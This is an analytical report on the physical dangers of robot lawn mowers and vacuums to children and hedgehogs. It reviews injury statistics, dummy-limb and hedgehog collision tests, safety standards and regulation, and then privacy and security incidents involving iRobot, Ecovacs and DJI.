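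The register may also be missing the victims who matter most here, including small children. It selects accidents partly by what the patient was doing, and only three of the 4,178 patients were aged five or under. Small children spend plenty of time in Danish gardens, so the activity code probably refers to garden work, and staff probably file a toddler's accident under play. Somebody is always gardening when an ordinary mower is running, but a robot often mows when nobody is, so an accident with one may not be counted as a garden accident.

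### A larger American system

CPSC announced a replacement, NEISS-R, in July 2026 and expects it to be fully working by the beginning of 2027. Hospitals will send data electronically, so people will no longer read and code records by hand. The new system is meant to cover all 50 states, including 14 where the old one has no hospitals. CPSC argues the change will reveal rare and emerging hazards sooner. It should also reduce mistakes, since the manual system produces tens of thousands of erroneous data points a year, according to Route Fifty's *Trump administration softens demand for hospitals to share emergency room medical records* (2026).

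Sampling more hospitals would still leave too few robot mower cases in the example above. Foley & Lardner's *CPSC Announces Updated National Electronic Injury Surveillance System* (2026), a law firm's briefing, puts the new sample at 100 hospitals, which would raise the expected number of cases from 2.8 to 4. The firm also reports that annual records will grow from about 400,000 to roughly two million. If robot injuries grew in proportion, there would be 14 cases, still fewer than the 20 that CPSC requires.

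Half of the records for 2023 reached CPSC within a week of treatment, so speed is not the main obstacle. Software that searches a doctor's full notes for words such as "robot" would help most in finding injuries from autonomous devices, because it would bypass both the product codes and the 400-character summary. It would still miss cases where nobody wrote such a word down. CPSC's announcement contains no new product code for robots and no plan to ask patients whether a machine was running by itself.

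The privacy objections concern which patients' records leave the hospital and whether those records identify them. KFF Health News' *Trump Administration Demands Hospitals Share Emergency Room Records* reported that CPSC had been pressing hospital executives to give a private contractor, Konza Health, identifiable records of all emergency patients, including those whose visits had nothing to do with a product. According to Griffin, the data included names, addresses and diagnoses, and a CPSC official indicated in emails that hospitals had to take part. Under the old system, hospitals generally withheld names, birthdates and addresses.

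CPSC's *NEISS* argues that federal privacy law lets hospitals give records to a public health authority without the patient's consent, and that a separate rule requires them to make electronic records available to such an authority on request, unless an exception applies. CPSC also promises to collect only the data it needs and to support removing patients' identities before the data reach the agency. Critics doubt both CPSC's legal authority and its safeguards. Democratic lawmakers asked CPSC to suspend the programme, according to KFF Health News' *Democrats Demand Trump Administration Halt Collection of Patients' ER Records*, and the American Hospital Association wants a public consultation first. By November, CPSC had confirmed that participation was voluntary, according to Foley & Lardner.

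Consumer Reports' *Product Injury Data Should Be Modernized* argues that CPSC can update its data without having a contractor collect personal information. This is mostly right for robots, because an analyst needs to know the type of machine, its model and what it was doing, not the patient's name. But CPSC does need contact details for follow-up interviews, in which it asks injured people for information missing from the hospital record. It selects about 7,000 cases a year for this, reaches about 1,025 of the patients and completes 750 interviews. Better contact details would presumably raise the number of interviews, and an interview may be the only way to learn whether a mower's obstacle sensor had been working. CPSC could get the same benefit without collecting every patient's address by asking hospitals to contact the few patients it wants to interview.

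### Two infants and a sleeping woman

There are no usable statistics, so the clearest evidence of people being hurt comes from individual accidents. In Carinthia, in southern Austria, a robot mower ran into an 11-month-old boy crawling through a garden and severely injured his foot. The Österreichischer Tierschutzverein, an animal-protection association, described the accident in a press release calling for a ban on robot mowers at night. A robot mower also hurt an infant in Piesendorf, in the province of Salzburg, in 2025.

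The association's account of the Carinthia incident is too brief to show whether the mower failed to detect the boy, took him for something it could push through, or reacted too late. Many robot mowers rely on a collision to detect an obstacle. A crawling infant is hard for these mowers to detect because a small foot could slip under the edge of the cover before the child's body pushes against the cover with enough force.

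A crawling infant is also a standard example of an edge environment, but calling it that is too lenient on manufacturers, because they foresaw the danger. As the association points out, they warn owners not to leave children and pets unsupervised in the garden while the mower is running. This makes owners responsible for preventing injuries, which is a lot to ask when people buy the mower so that they don't have to be there while it runs.

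The best-known injury from a robot vacuum happened in South Korea in 2015. A woman in Changwon was sleeping on the floor at home when the vacuum sucked in her hair. She could not free herself and called the emergency services, who released her. The vacuum's brushes and motor worked as intended, since it was built to pick up hair from floors, but it failed to recognise that this hair belonged to a person. Sleeping on the floor is common in Korea, and designers can overlook conditions that are ordinary in other countries.

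Cases like these prove that an accident can happen and give some idea of how, but not how often. A vacuum that catches a sleeping woman's hair makes news around the world, whereas an old man who breaks his hip tripping over the same model probably does not make the local paper. The Korean accident might also be missing from hospital statistics, since the woman mainly needed someone to take the machine apart. But injuries to infants, as in the Austrian accidents, almost always lead to treatment, so hospitals must have much better information on them than the public does.

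### Counting injured hedgehogs

Systems such as NEISS count only human patients. The best figures for animals come from Anne Berger, a biologist at the Leibniz Institute for Zoo and Wildlife Research. Her paper *Occurrence and Characteristics of Cut Injuries in Hedgehogs in Germany* (2024) covers 370 cases from across the country over 16 months in 2022 and 2023, and many of the animals died.

The 370 hedgehogs had cuts, but it is not certain that robots caused all of them. The person who finds a hedgehog has rarely seen the accident, so rescuers infer the cause from the wound, the place and the time. Hedgehogs roll up when threatened instead of running away, and the Österreichischer Tierschutzverein explains that a robot mower can then drive over them, leaving deep cuts or severed limbs. Researchers had already tested this with dead hedgehogs and real mowers. But a string trimmer pushed into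 long grass can also cut open a sleeping hedgehog.

The time of day helps to separate injuries caused by robot mowers from those caused by trimmers. Hedgehogs forage in the evening and at night, when hardly anyone is using a trimmer but a robot may be running on a schedule. A fresh wound therefore points to a robot if the animal is found on an open lawn at dawn, and to a person if it is found beside a newly trimmed hedge in the afternoon. The day of the week may help too. German noise rules keep most people from using motorised garden tools on Sundays, so if robots cause many of the wounds, the number of new ones should not fall much that day.

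This reasoning works only if someone finds the animal quickly. An injured hedgehog may hide for days, and by then no one knows the hour or day of the accident. Delays also smooth out any weekly pattern, so a steady flow of injured animals is weaker evidence against causes other than robots than it appears. Without a witness or a mower with blood on its blades, a rescuer can usually say at most that a robot was the likely cause.

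It is also hard to tell whether the problem is growing. The Österreichischer Tierschutzverein says injuries and deaths among small animals have increased strongly, but it gives no counts. It may well be right, since there are many more robot mowers now. But publicity leads more people to take hedgehogs to rescue centres and makes rescuers more likely to suspect a robot. All such counts also leave out animals that die unseen. Berger's 370 is best read as a minimum for cut injuries and an uncertain estimate of injuries caused by robots.

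### Have robots made gardens safer?

Ordinary mowers, the standard of comparison for robotic ones, are themselves dangerous. They sent 93,027 Americans to emergency departments in 2024, of whom about 15,200 were admitted to hospital or were dead on arrival. Some 91% of the injured were 25 or older. Many of them were presumably pushing, riding or repairing the mower, and a robotic mower doesn't need anyone to push or ride it.

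Children suffer some of the worst injuries. Jennissen, Krupp and colleagues (2023), in *Pediatric lawn mower-related injuries and contributing factors for bystander injuries*, report that lawn mowers injure about 10,000 American children a year, 5% of whom lose part of a limb. They also surveyed members and followers of two Facebook pages for people affected by mower accidents, and collected 140 cases involving riding mowers. The child was a bystander in 69% of these cases, and the mower was reversing in 59% of all the cases. Typically, a small child runs up behind the mower, where the driver can't see or hear them. Almost half of the drivers were the child's father or stepfather.

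The finding that 92% of the children had an amputation or a permanent disability does not apply to mower accidents in general, because support groups attract families with terrible injuries. The account of how the accidents happen is more useful. Nearly three-quarters of the injured bystanders had previously been given a ride on a mower, and Jennissen and colleagues suspect that this taught them to run towards it. Children cannot ride on a robot mower, which also has no distracted driver and is far lighter than a riding mower. Replacing a riding mower with a robot could well prevent the worst kind of accident in a family with a three-year-old. But a robot without a camera cannot see a child in front of it and stop, as a driver can.

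Robot mowers could reduce the total number of injuries while increasing the danger to children and animals. Most people hurt by ordinary mowers are adults, many of whom chose to operate one. An unattended robot does most of that work for them, so the remaining risk falls largely on people and animals that wander onto the lawn. Adults would still face some risk when cleaning the blades or freeing a stuck machine.

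The American figures are inconclusive. CPSC estimates that mowers injured 748 children under five in 2024, but it considers estimates below 1,200 unreliable. The estimate is also far below the roughly 2,500 implied by Jennissen and colleagues, who attribute about a quarter of 10,000 injuries to that age group. The difference could reflect a real improvement, the older data behind the 10,000 figure, or the change to a new sample of hospitals in 2024. It would be rash to credit robots with any improvement, because no one knows how many of the 748 injuries involved one.

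A fair comparison would need the type of mower recorded for every injury, along with who was hurt, how badly, and whether anyone was supervising the machine. Injuries would be better counted per lawn kept short for a season, since a short lawn is what the owner wants. A rate per hour of running time would be misleading, because a robot may mow for several hours a day to do what a person does in one hour a week. Researchers would also have to allow for differences between households. People who buy robots may have flatter lawns, more money or fewer small children, and many will keep an ordinary mower or a trimmer for the edges.

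To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two yearly injury rates, *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 7.84 × (*p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>)/(*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)² households in each group, according to a standard sample-size formula. Suppose ordinary mowing sends someone from one household in 1,000 to hospital each year, roughly in line with the American total, and robot mowers halve the risk. The study would have to follow about 47,000 households with robots and 47,000 without for a year.

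That is feasible for an insurer or a national health service, but it would reveal little about infants, whose injuries are much rarer. For infants, starting from the accidents would be more practical. Children's hospitals could record the type of mower in every case, and researchers could compare those families with similar families whose children were not hurt. The easiest first step would be to add a tick-box to the emergency form for whether the mower was operating by itself.

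## Tests of robot mowers on dummy limbs and hedgehogs

Testers can find out whether a robot mower would cut a child without waiting for an accident, by laying a dummy foot on the grass and sending the mower at it. These tests cannot show how often mowers encounter children, but the testers know the model, the position of the body and exactly what happened, which hospital files hardly ever contain. The tests also make it fairly easy to identify which stage of the mower's operation failed, and in most of them it was sensing.

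### How a mower detects a body

Many mowers that detect obstacles by running into them have a plastic cover that floats on the chassis and a sensor that registers when a collision shifts the cover. Others measure the current in the wheel motors, which rises when something blocks the wheels. Either signal makes the mower back off and turn. As a backup, lift and tilt sensors stop the blades if the body rises or tips, either because somebody has picked the mower up or because it is climbing over something. The LawnBott and Honda recalls concerned failures in this shutoff system.

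If the mower detects a body too late, the injury depends largely on blade design. Fixed blades are rigid and need a powerful motor. Pivoting blades are small and hang loosely from a spinning disc, so they fold back when they hit something harder than grass. Some mowers also have a skid plate, which shields the blades from hard objects. Manufacturers also set the blades back from the edge of the cover so that toes poking under it do not reach them immediately.

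If the blades start 15 centimetres behind the mower's front edge and it drives at half a metre a second, it has only 0.3 seconds to detect a collision and react. A body low enough to slide under the cover without pushing it reaches the blades before any sensor responds.

Newer mowers try to detect obstacles from a distance with ultrasonic sensors, cameras or lidar. This could prevent contact altogether, but software has to interpret the sensor data, for example to classify a brown lump in the grass as a molehill or an animal.

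### The test foot in the European standard

The European standards committee CENELEC publishes the main safety standard for robot mowers, EN 50636-2-107. Once the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, regulators presume that mowers built to it meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

CENELEC's *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2020) describes how to check whether a foot can reach the blades. The tester stands the mower on a hard, flat surface and pushes a foot-shaped probe towards the blades from all sides, first with the sole level and then tilted by up to 15 degrees. The tester stops when the horizontal force reaches 20 newtons (roughly the weight of two kilograms), the cover lifts or moves, or the probe reaches the blades' path. The mower fails if the probe enters that path. Because the mower is standing still, this procedure tests the shape of the cover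 and does not test the obstacle sensors.

The standard originally tested mowers with a probe representing an adult's foot. CENELEC's *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2018) added a standing child's foot, using the same static procedure. The 2020 amendment added a kneeling child's foot, tested with the mower running in automatic mode. It also specifies the hardness and friction of the probe's sole, presumably because friction affects whether a mower pushes a foot away or climbs over it. Countries had until September 2022 to withdraw conflicting national standards.

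The UK committee voted against the European standard and considered the 60-degree angle at which the lift sensor operates too large. The British standards body BSI still had to publish the text as a British standard, but noted the committee's vote in the foreword.

A mower can also have all the right paperwork without anyone checking how it behaves. In May 2018, Sweden's work-environment authority opened the boxes of 19 models during unannounced visits to shops around Stockholm. Arbetsmiljöverket's *Marknadskontroll av robotgräsklippare i butik* (2018) reports that all 19 had the required CE mark, declaration of conformity, warning labels and Swedish instructions, including a warning never to let children near a running mower. The authority had received reports of technical faults, near misses and injuries, but its inspectors did not test the mowers' performance.

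### Feet, then arms

In one round of tests, the German consumer organisation Stiftung Warentest ran eight mowers at mock feet and fingers. All eight detected a standing child as an obstacle, but two did not stop for a crawling child and drove over the dummy feet, according to a dpa news agency report in The Star. The testers lowered every mower's overall grade by half a grade because of safety concerns, and none scored better than "satisfactory".

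The results probably differ between postures because a standing child's shin blocks the mower's cover, while a crawling child's foot, like that of the infant injured in Carinthia, lies flat on the grass.

The results for feet were better in the 2022 round. *Robot lawnmowers flunk test by consumer organisation «Stiftung Warentest»* (Jungfer, 2022), an article for the online retailer Galaxus, reports that no mower in that year's test injured the child's test foot, because the sensors stopped the blades in time. But Stiftung Warentest also used a child's test arm, a wooden stick four centimetres thick and 55 centimetres long, and all but one of the mowers cut it. The exception, the Einhell Freelexo, was only "satisfactory" at mowing. The Star's *Cutting edge robot mowers won't stop for toddler fingers, tests show* concluded that a toddler whose arm, hand or fingers got in a mower's way would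 more than likely suffer severe injuries.

The 2022 round took place after CENELEC had added its kneeling-child test. Because the rounds tested different models, their results cannot prove that the standard made mowers safer for feet. Still, mowers that are safe for feet but unsafe for arms are what we would expect if manufacturers had designed them around a test foot.

The arm test uses a stick, which can't react to the mower as a child would. A child might pull back when the cover bumps an elbow, or hear the mower coming and crawl away, but might equally reach towards it. Jungfer points out that slightly older children may want to find out what goes on underneath. The test is therefore a poor guide to how many children the mower will injure, although it is a good test of the mower's ability to protect a limb.

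*Robot mower tested by "Stiftung Warentest"* (Jungfer, 2024) reports that seven of the eight mowers in the 2024 round met the European standard for children's feet. They did worse on Stiftung Warentest's own, stricter tests, and none earned a "good" overall. The organisation held that a mower that could injure a child's arms or feet cannot be good. Yet it was more lenient than usual, giving a "sufficient" where a safety failure often means a "poor". In 2022, safety had made up just 10% of the overall score, so a mower could cut the test arm and still rank among the best, and shoppers who look only at the final grade learn little about the danger to a child.

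Other testers may miss the problem. The consumer organisation Consumer NZ says its most important safety test is putting a fake foot in the mower's path, and it penalises any mower that keeps moving and cutting. Most of the mowers that cut Stiftung Warentest's wooden arm would presumably have passed this test.

### Eighteen mowers and 70 dead hedgehogs

*Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level* (Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues, 2021) reports the most detailed published experiment. The researchers collected 70 hedgehogs that had died in Danish rescue centres without visible injuries, froze them and thawed them for the tests. They chose 18 mowers, five with fixed blades and 13 with pivoting ones, to represent the European market.

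The researchers tested each mower on a hedgehog from each of four weight classes: dependent young under 200 grams, independent juveniles, adults, and large adults of 900 grams or more. They placed each animal in three positions: on its side with its back to the mower, as if curled up; on its side with its belly exposed; and upright, facing the mower. Each mower therefore went through 12 tests, for a total of 216. The mower usually started three metres away, far enough to reach full speed with its blades turning, and the researchers scored each collision on a damage scale.

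| Category | What the mower did | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Turned away without touching the hedgehog | None |
| 1 | Nudged it and turned away | None |
| 2 | Flipped or partly lifted it, then turned away | A slight bruise at worst |
| 3 | Drove onto it without breaking the skin | Cut spines or minor bruising at worst |
| 4 | Drove onto it and injured it with the blades | From a small puncture to decapitation |
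| A | Drove over a hedgehog under 200 grams that lay below the blades | None visible |

No mower scored a 0 in any test. Every machine had to touch a hedgehog to detect it, including those with ultrasonic sensors and the one with a camera. None detected the smallest animals. In 36 of the 54 tests on them, the mower passed over the body without leaving a mark, but this result probably makes the machines look safer than they are. The researchers had set the blades to their highest position to spare the grass, and a lower setting for a shorter lawn would bring the blades closer to a baby hedgehog.

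Excluding category A, the blades injured the hedgehog in 45 of 180 tests, or a quarter. The rate varied widely between models. The Gardena Sileno Life never drove onto the hedgehog and caused no injuries in ten tests, while the STIHL iMow 422PC injured it in eight of ten. The Stiga Autoclip 530 SG drove onto the hedgehog in all nine of its tests but broke the skin in only two, so its sensors missed the animal every time, but its lift or tilt protection usually prevented a wound.

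Rasmussen and colleagues then compared mowers with and without particular features. The table gives the share of tests that ended in category 4.

| Feature | Injuries with it | Injuries without it |
|---|---|---|
| Pivoting blades | 18 of 130 (14%) | 27 of 50 (54%) |
| Skid plate | 1 of 38 (3%) | 44 of 142 (31%) |
| Front-wheel drive | 1 of 29 (3%) | 44 of 151 (29%) |
| Ultrasonic sensors | 5 of 39 (13%) | 40 of 141 (28%) |
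| Camera | 3 of 11 (27%) | 42 of 169 (25%) |
| Collision sensor (instead of motor-current detection) | 31 of 80 (39%) | 14 of 100 (14%) |

The differences for blades, skid plates, front-wheel drive and collision sensors were statistically significant. But the researchers compared finished products, which differed in several features at once, rather than varying one feature at a time. As Rasmussen and colleagues point out, all the mowers with front-wheel drive or ultrasonic sensors also had pivoting blades. All four mowers with skid plates were Husqvarna Automowers, so the plate's apparent benefit could come from anything else that Husqvarna does well. Dedicated collision sensors were associated with more dangerous mowers, but the sensors are unlikely to be the cause. More likely, several of the worst machines happened to have one.

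The significance tests also treat each collision as independent, although ten collisions with one bad mower mostly provide information about that mower. Comparing mowers instead of collisions is fairer, and pivoting blades still look safer. Each of the five fixed-blade mowers caused injuries in at least 22% of its tests. Only three of the 13 mowers with pivoting blades reached that rate, and seven caused no injuries. But pivoting blades do not guarantee safety. The worst mower in the experiment, the Honda Miimo HRM 3000, had them and caused injuries in eight of nine tests.

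Comparing these results with Stiftung Warentest's shows how much a mower's result can depend on the test body. The Husqvarna Automower 305 never broke a hedgehog's skin, and in 2022 it did not injure the child's foot. But it must have cut the wooden arm, since only the Einhell did not. STIHL's RMI 422 also did not injure the child's foot that year, while the closely related 422PC was among the worst for hedgehogs. A standing leg blocks the mower's cover, but an arm can lie beneath it, and a hedgehog may roll along in front of the cover or lift it. A mower that passes a test with one body in one posture can still fail with another, and children often crawl, sit and lie on lawns.

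### What live hedgehogs do

The 2021 experiment might have exaggerated the danger because it used dead animals, which cannot run away. *Facing Danger* (Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues, 2023) tested this by placing 50 live hedgehogs in front of an Automower without blades. All the hedgehogs had been judged ready for release from a Danish rescue centre. Each faced the mower twice at night, once with its headlights on and once with them off. A member of staff held a rope tied to the mower, which stopped one metre away from the first ten animals and half a metre away from the rest.

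The hedgehogs ran away in 15 of the 100 encounters. In 43, they stayed as the researchers had placed them, upright with the snout tucked in, and in one they curled up. They could have outrun the mowers, since a hedgehog can run at up to 50 metres a minute and the fastest Husqvarna mower reached 39, according to figures in the 2021 paper.

Hedgehogs therefore seem far more likely to stand still as a mower approaches than to roll up, as campaigners say they do. Nobody knows what these animals would have done if the mower had touched them. They were more cautious the second time, so hedgehogs may learn to avoid mowers if the first encounter does them no harm. Younger animals were bolder than adults, but 35 of the 50 were hand-raised juveniles that had probably never met a mower, so wild ones may behave differently.

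### A crash test for hedgehogs

The postures of the live hedgehogs shaped a second round of collision tests. In *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs*, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2023) ran 19 mowers at dead juvenile hedgehogs in six positions, this time on a coconut mat, the surface CENELEC recommends for safety tests. They offered to include any manufacturer's machines, but only STIHL and Husqvarna supplied any. The team tested 17 of the 19 mowers at Husqvarna's headquarters.

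The hedgehog's height mattered most. The probability of injury rose with height up to about seven centimetres and then fell. This fits how mowers sense obstacles, because a very low body passes under the blades and a tall one pushes the cover, while a body in between can get under the cover and still reach the blades.

Blade type, skid plates and the other design features had no clear effect this time, which appears to contradict the 2021 results. The new analysis was better in that it accounted for differences between individual models, but only two of the 19 mowers had fixed blades, far too few for a convincing comparison. The earlier evidence for pivoting blades therefore still holds, while the evidence for skid plates and front-wheel drive looks weaker. The newly tested models generally did less harm, which Rasmussen and colleagues saw as reason for optimism.

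They also proposed a standard test with two dummies, one seven centimetres tall and the other at least ten. The mower would meet each dummy 60 times, 20 times in each of three upright positions. It would fail if any result fell in category 4, and it would need every result to be in categories 0 to 2 to earn a "safe for hedgehogs" label.

The large number of trials is justified. If a mower causes no injuries in *n* independent tests, the highest injury rate compatible with that record at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>. For the Gardena Sileno Life's ten tests without injury in 2020, that is 26%, so a mower that injured one hedgehog in four could have had the same record by luck. After 60 tests without injury, the limit falls to about 5%. Even with all 120 trials, a mower that injured 1% of hedgehogs would have a 30% chance of finishing without a category 4 result. On a lawn that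 hedgehogs cross every night, a 1% risk per encounter could still eventually kill one.

Child safety tests could use the same approach, with dummies of several heights and postures and enough repetitions to estimate a failure rate. However, Rasmussen and colleagues warn that a faulty dummy could lead manufacturers to change their designs in ways that harm hedgehogs.

### Cameras, lasers and body heat

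The early tests gave little evidence that cameras protect hedgehogs. The only camera mower in the 2021 experiment, the Robomow RS635 PRO, injured hedgehogs about as often as the average machine, but it also had fixed blades. None of the 19 mowers in the second round had a camera. One of them turned away from a hedgehog without touching it, but drove onto the animal when the researchers repeated the test. They suspect that the first time it had reacted to something larger in the background, such as the camera filming the test.

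The newest results are better. *Igel vor Mährobotern wirksam schützen* (Ebner, Mayer and colleagues, 2026), a motion that the Green group put to the German parliament in May 2026, acknowledges that newer machines have made substantial progress, especially those that combine cameras with laser sensors. It also cites a German test from 2025 in which five models did not reliably avoid hedgehogs. The motion argues for stricter rules, so its signatories had no obvious reason to exaggerate the progress.

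Husqvarna's *Questions and answers about robotic mower safety* describes a camera system launched in 2026 that identifies objects and, according to the company, avoids hedgehogs even at night. Husqvarna gives no detection rate, so we can't compare this claim with the 2021 results. SmartHome Kompass' *47 % der verletzten Igel sterben* reports that at the IFA 2026 electronics fair, Husqvarna's competitor eufy showed a mower that recognises hedgehogs by their body heat, which should help in the dark.

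Camera mowers can also misinterpret what is in front of them, which a bump sensor cannot do. In Stiftung Warentest's 2024 round, camera mowers from Einhell and Worx navigated without a boundary wire by staying on whatever was green. They had trouble wherever the border of the lawn was too narrow, and one kept heading for the neighbour's grass, apparently stopped only by the fence. Its camera detected the grass correctly, but its software could not distinguish the neighbour's grass from the owner's. Better navigation is possible. The magazine *selbst ist der Mann* tested eight wire-free mowers in 2025, and the best scored 84 out of 100, according to Digitec's *Robot mower tested* (2025). One of the eight failed the test over safety.

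### Night-time bans

The simplest way to protect hedgehogs is to mow in daylight. Cologne, Leipzig, Mainz, Göttingen and Munich have restricted night mowing, according to Ebner and colleagues, and more than 160,000 people have signed a petition for a national ban. The motion acknowledges that councils cannot check whether owners comply and that some doubt they have the legal power to set mowing hours.

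It therefore proposes putting the restriction into the software. From 2027, manufacturers would have to prevent new mowers from running between an hour before sunset and an hour after sunrise, whatever the owner's settings. They would have until March 2027 to send a free update to mowers already in use that have either an app or both a light sensor and an internet connection. Club sports grounds would be exempt. By 2030, a mower would need a hedgehog-safety certificate to go on sale, a requirement preferably introduced through a change to the CENELEC standard. These proposals come from one parliamentary group and are not law.

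Some Husqvarna models already have a setting that parks the mower from sunset to sunrise, but the owner has to switch it on. In answer to critics, the company also cites pivoting blades on every mower, skid plates or front-wheel drive on most, and a five-second delay before the blades start when the mower leaves its charging station, which gives an animal sheltering underneath time to get away. Apart from the delay, these measures match the features that did well in 2021. The company does not explain why night parking is optional, though owners may well want the lawn free during the day.

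That preference affects children's safety. A mower running at two in the morning endangers hedgehogs but is unlikely to encounter a toddler. Running it in the afternoon instead protects most hedgehogs, but that is when children are most likely to be on the grass. A ban on night mowing therefore makes it more important that mowers can detect a crawling child, unless owners run them during school hours or while a small child is asleep indoors.

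### Machinery rules from January 2027

The CENELEC standard supports the EU's 2006 Machinery Directive, which Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 will replace in January 2027. Under the regulation, machines that travel and work without an operator must either stay inside an enclosed zone with protective devices around it or be able to detect nearby people, domestic animals and other obstacles that could create a danger. An ordinary garden is hardly such a zone, so most robot mowers will presumably need to rely on detection.

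It is less clear whether bumping into a child will count as detecting one. A draft amendment to the mower standard, CENELEC's *Sicherheit elektrischer Geräte für den Hausgebrauch und ähnliche Zwecke* (2026), defines an obstruction sensor as one that senses a person or obstruction by physical contact or by other means, which suggests that bump sensors are expected to remain acceptable. The regulation also does little to protect hedgehogs, because they are not domestic animals and rarely endanger people.

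Manufacturers will need an outside body to assess any safety function that depends on machine learning with "self-evolving" behaviour. This could apply to a camera system that keeps learning in the garden. A system that the manufacturer trains once and leaves unchanged may fall outside the rule, even if it is the only thing that stops the mower from reaching a child. Manufacturers must also protect safety-related software against accidental or deliberate corruption, a new requirement that matters for any mower that updates over the internet.

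None of this applies to mowers people already own. Some were made before 2018, when the standard's only test foot was adult-sized.

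## Security flaws and leaked recordings

Stiftung Warentest's dummy-foot tests show how a mower behaves when it follows its maker's software. Security researchers study what happens when a stranger gains access to the machine or to files it has sent elsewhere. They usually report a flaw to the maker privately, allow time for repairs, and then publish an account, known as a disclosure. These disclosures, along with press investigations into what companies do with recordings, are the main public record of how household data leaks. They explain causes well, because the finder had to understand the flaw, but they rarely show how many people were actually spied on.

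### What a home robot collects and where it can leak

The maps and pictures a robot vacuum uses to navigate can also be useful to its maker. Schneier (2024), in *Deebot Robot Vacuums Are Using Photos and Audio to Train Their AI*, reports that the privacy policy of Ecovacs, a Chinese maker of vacuums and mowers, lets it collect data for research, including the map of the house, voice recordings from the microphone, and photos and videos from the camera. Ecovacs may keep recordings and pictures even after the owner deletes them in the app.

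Routine data can be revealing too. A cleaning schedule suggests when nobody is at home, and a device's internet address gives its approximate location. A robot also has to store the Wi-Fi password, which may give an attacker access to every other device in the house.

This data can leak from the device, from the maker's servers, or through people the maker pays to review it. A flaw in a device often exposes one home at a time, but a flaw in a server can expose every customer at once. Encryption between the robot and the server protects the data only in transit, so it doesn't stop someone who has access to the server or has received the files from the maker.

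### Images from iRobot's test vacuums

In 2020, development versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 photographed a woman on the toilet and a young child. PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet* (2022) describes how iRobot sent the images to Scale AI, which hires workers around the world to label objects in pictures, such as chairs or shoes. Recognition software learns from many thousands of these labelled examples. Workers in Venezuela posted some of the pictures in private groups on Facebook and Discord.

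The leak was a failure of data handling and required no break-in, because the labellers needed the images for their work. MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) reports that the workers shared at least 15 images and that others had probably leaked too.

iRobot's chief executive, Colin Angle, argued that the company needed such images to train its software, and that they came from employees and paid data collectors who had signed consent agreements, not from customers. The general agreement did mention machine learning. But none of the copies that testers gave the magazine stated that other people would look at the pictures. An iRobot spokesman replied that tests meant for labelling had their own specific terms.

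The company also encouraged participants to keep anything sensitive, including children, out of the rooms where the robot ran. That is difficult in an occupied home when the robot runs several times a week for weeks. The privacy campaigner Albert Fox Cahn pointed out that the person who signed was in effect consenting for everyone else in the house.

Angle was right that someone has to label the training images, but iRobot could have blurred faces and removed intimate pictures first, since a worker can label a sofa without seeing the face of the person on it. This would not have solved the problem completely, because an automatic filter would miss some images, and a vacuum that is supposed to avoid a crawling infant may need pictures of infants in its training data.

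iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI shortly after the magazine asked about the images in autumn 2022, roughly two years after the robots had taken them. It said it had notified the people in the 15 images, but did not answer whether it would notify other participants. Ending the contract stopped Scale AI's workers from receiving new pictures, but it could not retrieve the screenshots.

### Ecovacs vacuums in American homes

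In one week of May 2024, hackers took over at least three Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuums in Minnesota, Texas and California. Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets* reports that they used the vacuums' speakers, cameras and remote controls. One victim, the Minnesota lawyer Daniel Swenson, heard his vacuum making a noise like a broken-up radio signal.

According to OECD's *Robot Vacuum Hacked to Hurl Racial Slurs* (2025), Ecovacs blamed credential stuffing, in which an intruder tries usernames and passwords stolen from one website on another in case people have reused them. But PC Gamer reports that the abuse continued after Swenson changed his password and stopped only when he switched the vacuum off.

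This is evidence against the company's explanation but doesn't disprove it. If a service doesn't log everyone out when a password changes, an intruder who is already logged in can stay logged in. The owner would then have made a mistake by reusing a password, but Ecovacs would have failed to end the intruder's session.

Ecovacs also knew of a separate flaw, in its robots' Bluetooth connection, that could give a stranger access to the camera and microphone. The security researcher Dennis Giese had told the company about it in December 2023. Bitdefender's *Your robot vacuum cleaner might be spying on you* reports that Ecovacs still had not fixed the flaw when Australia's ABC News, with an owner's permission, used it to watch through his vacuum. The ABC published its report in October 2024, ten months after Giese's warning.

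The Bluetooth flaw probably does not explain the American takeovers. Bluetooth has a short range, so an attacker would first have to get near each house. Incidents in three distant states within a week suggest that the attacks came over the internet. It is still unclear how the intruders got in.

*ECOVACS lawnmowers and vacuums deterministic root password* (2025), a record from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, disclosed another weakness. Ecovacs had generated each robot's administrator password from its model and serial number, which made the password predictable. An attacker who had already found another way into the robot could use the password to take complete control.

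### A token for 7,000 vacuums

Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He wrote a program that identified itself to DJI's servers with his own vacuum's digital token. The servers gave him access to about 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. DroneXL (2026) reports that he could get live video, sound and floor plans, and that his program collected more than 100,000 messages in nine minutes.

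This happened because the system treated authentication, which establishes who someone is, as if it were authorisation, which establishes what that person may do. DJI's vacuums communicate through a message broker, a server that passes each message to the clients that have asked for it. The broker checked that Azdoufal was a genuine customer, but not that the messages he received came from his own vacuum.

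DJI pointed out that it had always encrypted the connection. DroneXL explains that this did not help because the broker passed the contents in readable form to any authenticated customer. The Romo also stored its room maps on the device rather than in the cloud, a sensible precaution against theft of a whole archive of maps. But Azdoufal could still produce an accurate plan of a stranger's home from the data passing through the broker.

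According to DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement*, the company found the problem during a routine review in late January 2026, before two outside researchers reported it. DJI released patches on February 8 and 10, so the repair took about two weeks. The first patch had not reached every server, so thousands of vacuums were still visible after a spokesperson said the flaw was fixed. At least one other flaw remained open on February 17, and The Verge, which broke the story, agreed not to describe it until DJI had repaired it.

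DJI promised Azdoufal $30,000 for one of his findings, according to an email he shared. DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* reports that the company confirmed paying an unnamed researcher but did not say what the payment was for.

The Romo has three security certifications, including one for the EU's radio equipment rules, and DJI cites them as evidence of its commitment to security. However, a device's certificate may reveal little about the servers behind it. A laboratory can take a vacuum apart and find nothing wrong when the fault is in a server's permission setting, which the maker can change at any time.

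### Finding flaws with an AI coding tool

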